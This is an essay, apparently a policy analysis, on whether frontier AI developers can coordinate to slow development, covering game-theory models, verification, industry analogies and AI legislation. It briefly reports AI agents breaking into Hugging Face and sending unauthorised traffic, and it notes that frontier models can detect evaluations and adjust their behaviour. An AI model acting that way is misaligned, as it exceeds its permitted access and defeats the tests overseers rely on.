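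Amodei's plan for agreements between countries also has stages. ABC News reports that he suggests first banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, then moving to tests before release, and only then to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The early stages would not slow anyone down much, so a country's compliance with them would be little evidence of whether it would accept the speed limit.

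An independent referee can decide whether the trigger has occurred without showing one company's secrets to another. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses related work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause too. They resume only when their precautions reach agreed thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every participant's models. Because the trigger is a test result, no developer has to wait for a rival to act first.

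METR's access to Anthropic could become the basis for a referee's role, but a referee for a mutual pledge would need similar access to both companies, or two referees would have to apply the same standard. Independence is also a concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA. A company would have good reason to doubt a finding that its rival had complied if the rival had picked the referee and edited the report.

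### A pledge that needs every rival

Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This is a fair objection to any industry-wide pledge that requires unanimity. If ten rivals each have an independent 80% chance of joining, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will join. A company can make such a pledge while confident that it will never have to keep it, so the pledge is poor evidence that the company is willing to slow down.

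The objection is weaker if the pledge requires fewer rivals to join. If three rivals each have an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 51%, but the chance that at least two do is 90%. But a company that doesn't join gains from the others' restraint if it is level with them. If it is well behind, the signatories can slow down for some time before it catches up.

A pledge could therefore cover only the developers close to the frontier. Amodei reasoned similarly in September. He wanted companies in democratic countries to slow down together, but by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, because a longer slowdown would let those projects pull ahead.

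A company could also scale its action to the number of rivals that join, for example by delaying a training run by two weeks for each rival that does the same. One refusal would then shorten the delay instead of cancelling it. None of the published clauses works this way.

In November Anthropic acted without making its action conditional on rivals. Amodei described its delay and its 14-day wait as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Tech Trenches replied that this pledge "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", because Anthropic decides when it has done enough. The criticism is accurate, but Anthropic did delay, whereas nobody has reported any slowdown under the June pledge.

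### Limiting the risk or limiting the delay

Developers that agree to slow down together must still decide what to promise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A *risk ceiling* caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, which the AI Futures Project suggests setting at 1% for each company. A *development deadline* caps how many months later any level of capability may arrive than it would at full speed, so that slowing down doesn't hand the lead to a rival.

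A company that promises both is betting on how productive safety research will be, which nobody has measured. Gan works through an example based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Without protection, the most capable model in his scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

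Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30 months. The company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. If it were half as productive, the safety work would take more than 34 months even if it used all the computing power, so the company would have to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

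Gan's best method for keeping both promises is for the developer to spend its computing power on safety first, then carry out the development it would have done at full speed. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, which leaves more for safety work.

This method never requires the productivity of safety research to be more than 21% above the bare minimum. At that level, one version reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. A company with Anthropic's computing contracts could hardly go two years without sales. If safety research is as productive as Gan originally assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers requires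 only 7.5 months of learning first, and they lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

The model has one developer and treats the rival only as a limit on how long that developer can delay, so it can't show whether two companies would keep such promises to each other. It does show that enforcing a ceiling would require someone to assess the danger itself, while enforcing a pause of fixed length would require checking that capability research has stopped and that the computing power has gone to safety. Rivals would probably find the pause easier to agree on, but they would not know in advance how much it would improve safety.

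Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead combines a kind of ceiling on risk with a deadline. The company will delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If safety research is slow, the lead will run out first, and Anthropic will be free to continue with the risk uncontained.

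## When mutual restraint holds and when it breaks down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and try to explain why such an agreement is difficult. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without a government making them.

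### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In the later model, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. Nobody is in danger while the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes past that threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

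A company with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*).

α measures how much a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both developers earn more when they advance together. If they both pace, they move at speed *g* and never pass the safety threshold, but if they both race, they move at speed 1 and pass it.

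Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the *effective hazard*. The real hazard may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant rate at which racing would be worth as much to a company as it is under the real hazard.

Pacing together costs each company (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth, because both advance more slowly. A company that slows down while its rival races loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. These two costs divide the possibilities into three regions.

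- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing can last. Either company could do better by racing than by keeping to a shared safe pace.
- If it lies between the two costs, both outcomes are possible. Each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last and constant racing cannot. A company slightly ahead would rather slow down for a while than take the risk, even against a rival that never slows.

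In the middle region, only the companies themselves enforce the pacing. Each can keep to the safe speed because, if either departed from it, both would race from then on.

Mutual restraint also depends on where the companies start. A company that is ahead has to give up its lead by waiting for the other to catch up. It will do this only if safety isn't too far behind capability. Otherwise waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so the leader keeps racing. Companies that delay an agreement while capability outpaces safety may therefore become unable to reach one.

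### A worked example

Suppose *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, with time in years. If both companies race, their profits grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year. If both pace, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 10%. The lower cut-off is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the upper one is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

A constant hazard of 0.10 means a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year, and 0.20 means an 18% chance. These companies race if the yearly risk from racing is below 9.5%, because the extra growth outweighs the danger for them. Above 18%, pacing can last without any threat of retaliation. Between 9.5% and 18%, whether they race or pace depends on what each expects the other to do.

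If the hazard is 0.15 and the companies discount future profits at 25% a year, pacing is worth a third more to each company than racing. But if each expects the other to race, both will, and the chance of a disaster reaches 50% in about four and a half years. (The model requires a discount rate above 20% here, because otherwise racing without a disaster would be infinitely valuable.)

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cut-offs fall to 0.05 and 0.10, because companies that keep pace with safety research give up less growth.

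More lucrative progress has the opposite effect. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If profit had grown that much, entirely because both companies were racing, α − β would be about 2.6 and the lower cut-off about 1.3 a year. The companies would then pace only if they thought racing carried at least a 73% chance of disaster within a year. These figures are only illustrative, because growth in the model continues at the same rate forever, which no company could manage. But they suggest that companies in a boom may need to see a very high risk of disaster before a mutual slowdown suits them.

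### How much secrecy pacing can survive

The model so far assumes that each company can see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add the deployment lag as a fixed period *L*, during which a new capability is invisible, earns no money and creates no danger. A company that races in secret gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which is six months of progress at full speed if *g* = 0.5 and the lag is one year.

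If the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off, joint pacing cannot last, however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper cut-off, joint pacing can last at any lag, because racing would not be worth the risk even if the rival never responded. Between the two, joint pacing can last only up to a certain lag, provided that the hazard stays below the upper cut-off however far capability gets ahead of safety. Racing is also a possible outcome at every lag and level of danger.

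Their formula gives the following limits for the worked example, with a constant hazard and a 25% discount rate.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 11% | 17 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4.1 years |
| 0.18 | 16% | 9.1 years |

These limits seem long because profits in the example grow slowly. If α, β, the discount rate and the hazard were all ten times as large, every limit would be a tenth as long, so 4.1 years would become about five months. Anthropic held back Mythos for about that long in 2026, although it announced the model partway through.

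In the model, two companies that care only about profit can therefore restrain each other if both believe the danger is high enough, which counts against the view that only law can make companies slow down. They also need to see each other's internal progress fairly soon after it happens, unless they think the danger is so high that they would keep to a safe pace without any threat from the other. A company can even gain by giving up some secrecy, since its rival then has less reason to race. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in November by publishing its perplexity scores.

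### What the model leaves out

In the example, both companies know how dangerous racing is and where the safety threshold lies. Real developers disagree about both, and a single optimist can make mutual restraint fail. If one company believes the hazard is 0.05, it will race. A rival that believes the hazard is 0.15 will then race too, because that is below the 0.20 at which it would slow down alone.

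As in Gan's model, the companies count only their own losses, so their cooperation may still be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some values in the middle region, both companies could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The worked example meets their conditions for this when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.15.

Treating hidden capabilities as harmless is another simplification. A model can do damage before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a secret run can endanger everyone before any outsider can detect it.

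The model also does not include a third company. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh argue that larger groups can still coordinate if everyone sees every stop at once, because each company that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn. This argument fails when companies are slow to learn that another has stopped, because a company may then wait too long for the others to follow. If detection is slow enough, the race can sustain itself until disaster strikes.

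Doubts about a rival's motives do similar damage. When each company thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium in that paper ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a company that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped is tempted to keep going until it has proof, and so is its rival. Even faster detection removes this problem, and an agreed starting date might also help.

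### What could reveal a hidden training run

A rival can respond to a hidden training run only after someone has detected it, recognised it as a breach and reported it, and each step adds delay.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising way to shorten the time it takes to detect a large training run. Such a run occupies many staff and chips, so an evaluator with wide access would probably notice it within days or weeks. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this, though it is only useful while the team is there.

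Assessors' access at OpenAI depends on what each evaluation needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They can also talk to the researchers responsible. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It should learn a lot about that run but might not notice another one elsewhere in the company.

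METR now has agreements with both companies, so it is well placed to compare them. But neither company has announced that METR may share what it has seen there with the other. If an evaluator discovers a breach and has to wait for a published report to disclose it, the rival could remain uninformed for months.

Computing records could be available sooner, because cloud providers see their customers' chip use almost immediately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites proposals to make these providers keep records and verify what developers do. But their records would reveal little about Google, because it trains its models in its own data centres. Someone would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, because both can run on the same chips.

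Developers can make some progress without a large training run. Ansari describes how they can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, or let a model use more computing power on each answer. In his illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ calculations in training might take only 10²⁴ if the model generates many attempts when answering. A company could keep its largest training run on hold and still make advances that wouldn't appear in a record of large runs.

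Incident reports arrive much later and only if something goes wrong. Even OpenAI's own engineers, who noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, did not understand its significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. It might have taken longer to find them if a rival's accident had not prompted it to look.

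Staff can know about a training run from the first day, and a company would struggle to hide a large one from them. Outsiders may not hear for a long time. OpenAI promised computing power to its superalignment team about ten months before the press first reported that the company had not delivered it. Staff who move between developers may spread such news faster, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can say.

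These sources would work better together. An evaluator who noticed a sudden rise in chip use would know where to look, and employees could explain what the chips were doing. Nobody has publicly tested such a combination against a company that was trying to hide a run.

### What the companies agreed in 2026

Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

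The same three companies planned to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A common standard would help them recognise a breach, but they would still need access to each other's unreleased work to find one.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, and both published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that they later came close to a further agreement. Such tests can expose a dangerous model only if the rival shares it.

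The White House accord may add another check. On 3 December, administration officials met its signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. An auditor could find a hidden run, but the run would not breach the accord because the accord sets no limit on speed.

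These arrangements mostly concern how safe each company's models are. No public description of them includes a requirement to tell rivals when a company starts a major training run or how fast it is progressing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines and a signatory of Pacing the Frontier (2026), wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

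Anthropic has said it would want a pause to include the leading developers, who would have to show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Anthropic offered the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country.

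AI development is harder to inspect than missiles are, because a company can copy a model in minutes and train it in a building that looks like any other data centre. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also shows that verification needs to last as long as the promise. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

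### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters that damaged the reputation of every company in them. The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the industry's main trade association had to sign up to codes of good practice, but for many years they reported on their own compliance.

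*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Members improved more slowly. One explanation is that poor performers could join for the reputation and then do little, because nobody inspected them or punished them for falling short.

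The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. The two findings are compatible because an accident can destroy the company's own plant, while neighbours suffer much of the harm from pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they will cooperate more readily to prevent break-ins that embarrass them than to reduce dangers that fall mainly on other people.

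American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. It shares its ratings privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company is embarrassed in front of his peers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

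The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant, backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how much this mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

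American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 90% in 2002, which suggests that operators became much better at running them. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
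| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies compete for customers | Yes | Very little at first | Intensely |
| Outsiders or peers inspect members | No | Yes | At some companies, with limits |
| Insurance costs depend on inspections | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator licenses each operator | No | Yes | No |
| Every relevant company takes part | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's prospectus shows that AI companies share the fear that first brought the nuclear operators together. The companies are also few enough for their leaders to know one another, and evaluators have begun to inspect some of them.

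AI companies differ from nuclear operators most in how much they compete. When the operators founded INPO, most were regional monopolies, so they could help each other run reactors better without losing customers. An AI company that shares a safety method may help a rival sell a better product, and one that admits an inspector may expose its research plans. A voluntary standards body with no insurer or regulator behind it would have more in common with early Responsible Care than with INPO. Lehane's comparison with aviation has the same weakness, because governments certify aircraft and can ground them.

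### Developers outside the pact

Every operator of an American commercial reactor belongs to INPO, and nobody can open a reactor without a licence. An agreement among AI companies would leave out some developers, who could keep racing while its members slowed down.

The members' lead over an outsider determines how long they can tolerate this. Measure the lead in months of progress at full speed. If members slow to a speed *s* and the outsider advances at speed *o*, it catches up after

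lead / (*o* − *s*) months.

Suppose that members move at half speed while the outsider moves at full speed. If American developers lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a Chinese developer would catch up within one to two years. By then the members would have made six to twelve months less progress than they would have at full speed. However much the members slow down, their total delay when the outsider catches up equals their original lead. They can use up that lead quickly by pausing completely or slowly by pacing.

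Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate, the lead would allow one year at most. An American company outside the group would be a more urgent problem. If it were three months behind and members slowed to half speed, it would catch up in six months. Members would therefore gain more by bringing in Meta or SpaceXAI, if either is that close, than by bringing in a Chinese developer a year behind.

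Outsiders may slow down when the leaders do, because some of them learn from the frontier companies' published research or train their models on the answers of better ones. If members slowed to half speed and this caused an outsider to slow to three-quarters of full speed, a six-month lead would last two years and allow a total delay of twelve months. But an outsider that steals a finished model can erase the lead immediately. Using a pause to protect model weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, could therefore allow a longer pause.

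Access to chips also matters. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls that help preserve it. The company benefits commercially from limits on its Chinese rivals, so its claim deserves some caution. More computing power may help American companies regain a lead they have used up, but it doesn't measure how many months ahead they are.

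Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different problem. A company that sells access to its model can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. Ansari notes that users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that cloud providers' controls are less effective when people run models on their own machines. Even if an open-weight developer stayed a year behind the leading developers, its release could give anyone the dangerous capabilities that leading models had a year earlier.

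Members could use that year to prepare. For example, if a frontier model can find flaws in widely used software, members can help fix them before an open-weight model finds them too. A lead of a few months may be enough for that, though not for defences that take years to build, such as better protection against engineered diseases.

A lead lets members of a pact tolerate a determined outsider only for a time. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, an outsider that moves faster than the members' speed, *g*, will eventually catch up with them. By then, safety research needs to have sped up or the outsider needs to have joined. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the two governments would find it harder than two American companies to see each other's progress. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor or control AI models in use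 and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. A pact that included China would probably need inspectors inside the data centres.

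## Laws that enforce pledges and laws that limit agreements

People who say that only law can make a company slow down usually mean a law that itself limits what companies can do. Few of the AI laws in force in 2026 do this. Most require a developer to follow a plan it wrote itself, which makes its promises more binding but lets it decide what to promise. Antitrust law may work against restraint, because it can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

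### How SB 53 enforces a company's own framework

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

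That fine is tiny for companies this large. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. But an official finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could also alarm customers and encourage shareholders to sue. Incident reports and whistleblower protections make a breach easier to discover, so the law raises *p* as well as *L*.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A developer can change its framework without the state's consent. It must give reasons if it weakens the framework, but the state cannot reject them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

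The law may not have covered that promise. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". This is understandable, because a company will hesitate to announce an ambitious goal if missing it is illegal. But the state may then be unable to enforce the company's most demanding promises.

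The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as "High" in hacking ability. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and saying the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows that vague wording can protect a company even after its framework becomes legally enforceable.

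SB 53 may also partly explain the best example of a framework binding a company, OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's development in August 2026. OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and ignoring the framework would have broken California law. OpenAI could have changed the rule instead, but it would have had to explain the change publicly just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

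New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties remain untested. The legislature originally wanted to ban developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's, but New York will require faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and will set up an office to oversee developers.

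Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which can make a breach harder to hide. But if an auditor checks a company against its own framework, the company still sets the standard.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with sales of $68 billion. These duties set a minimum only in broad terms. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice still decide how much risk they will accept, though the Commission can judge their limits inadequate.

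| Law | Who sets the safety standard | What the law adds | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Duty to follow its framework and explain changes | One prominent complaint, no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Faster incident reports and a state office | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly the developer | Outside audits | No known penalty |
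| EU AI Act | The law in broad terms, the developer in detail | Power to order changes or withdraw a model | No known penalty |

The clearest effect of these laws so far is on what companies publish, since several produced or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Evidence that law can make a company hold back a valuable product comes mainly from other industries. Rost examines American regulation of medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration that its device is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can later order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates this system's accountability as strong.

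But most of the devices perform one narrow task, and the agency's reviewers can still assess how well each device performs it. Rost notes that recent frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A licence for frontier models would therefore depend on tests that the models might be able to fool.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a company's pledge and a law. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, it calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls on what its models can do, a team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the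 accord also includes the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The accord sets no penalties. AI Central's newsletter piece *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the accord runs to 308 words, uses "should" throughout and asks only for things that every signatory already does. The last claim is probably too strong, because seven of the twelve developers' frameworks that researchers scored in 2025 got zero for internal audit. The accord may therefore require real changes at some companies, though hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model.

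Some of the deadlines the signatories accepted on 3 December are firmer than others. They agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December, according to Reuters. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet and review their compliance by then.

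Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor on time. They may not learn what the auditor finds, since the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. As Gan points out, the accord also lets each company develop as fast as it likes, and writing the accord's four layers into law would not change this.

Existing law could still punish a company that lied about its compliance. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and unfair competition, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. AI Central says the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about incidents involving their agents and how they contained those agents. The ban on deception covers any promise, including those outside a safety framework. But a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic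 did in February, has not necessarily deceived anyone.

### What developers asked Congress to require

Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for a federal law. The details below come mainly from Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

- *Risk assessment:* developers would assess the dangers before training a powerful model or using it internally.
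- *Testing and auditing:* independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block an unsafe one.
- *Embedded evaluators:* companies would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
- *A speed limit:* a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build a more capable successor.
- *Pacing:* companies could not train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards.

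The pacing principle resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would apply to every developer, and Anthropic could not cancel it.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, at most four to six generations a year could build on one another, but the rule would not limit how much better each generation was. As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, a developer would lose more progress if the new model was more useful. It would lose 10 to 15 days of progress if the model made research 20% faster, and 54 to 81 days if it made research ten times faster.

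Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a requirement to write risk reports without taking the risks seriously, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same if they chose. He also thinks tests would matter only if failing one had consequences.

Anthropic had proposed something weaker a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that the company's June 2026 framework for legislation included the power to block risky models and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient. Anthropic then sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable,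 near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After it leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text. He added that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to have been included. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says any override of state law should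 require. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

OpenAI has also asked for shared limits, but its chief scientist addressed that call to developers rather than Congress. The company has been less specific in Washington. In September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed both a House framework from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He described OpenAI's position as "Whatever we can get through".

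Others want much stricter laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify their compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Her plan is still an outline, but it would set minimum requirements that no company could change.

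### Whether such rules would protect large companies

David Sacks, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, called the two companies a duopoly and their talk of an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, similarly argues that Amodei's legislation lets companies that can afford many lawyers write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who would regulate it.

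One answer is to exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A startup would face no compliance costs until it was a substantial business. But a company trying to overtake Anthropic would probably cross one of those thresholds before it succeeded, and would then have to meet rules that its larger rival had helped design.

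The speed limit is harder to explain as a plan to shut out competitors. It would slow the companies whose new models advance the frontier, while a developer catching up might not have to wait at all. Amodei also says that obeying safety regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted lenient treatment from its regulator would probably ask for that protection. The critics have a stronger case against Anthropic's draft bill, which made it hard to block a model and would have removed some state rules.

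Even a sincere proposal can reduce competition, though this may have some benefit for safety. In Gan's model, two companies race less dangerously than three. But a law that left only a few developers would give them more power over customers and politicians, which could make the law harder to enforce.

### Passing a law and keeping it

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who has strongly opposed new guardrails, can veto a bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for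 rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

States may act sooner, but Congress can override them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

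Governments also delay and repeal their own rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed its effective date in 2025. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order lasted about 15 months, roughly half as long as Anthropic's promise to pause, before President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

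Statutes are usually harder to undo than presidential orders. A legislature has to vote in public to repeal a statute, and people who benefit from the law can campaign to keep it. A company can lobby for repeal, but it can't repeal the law by itself the way Anthropic's board could amend its own policy.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts automatically condemn "naked" restraints, such as fixing prices or agreeing to produce less solely to limit competition. They judge other agreements under a *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

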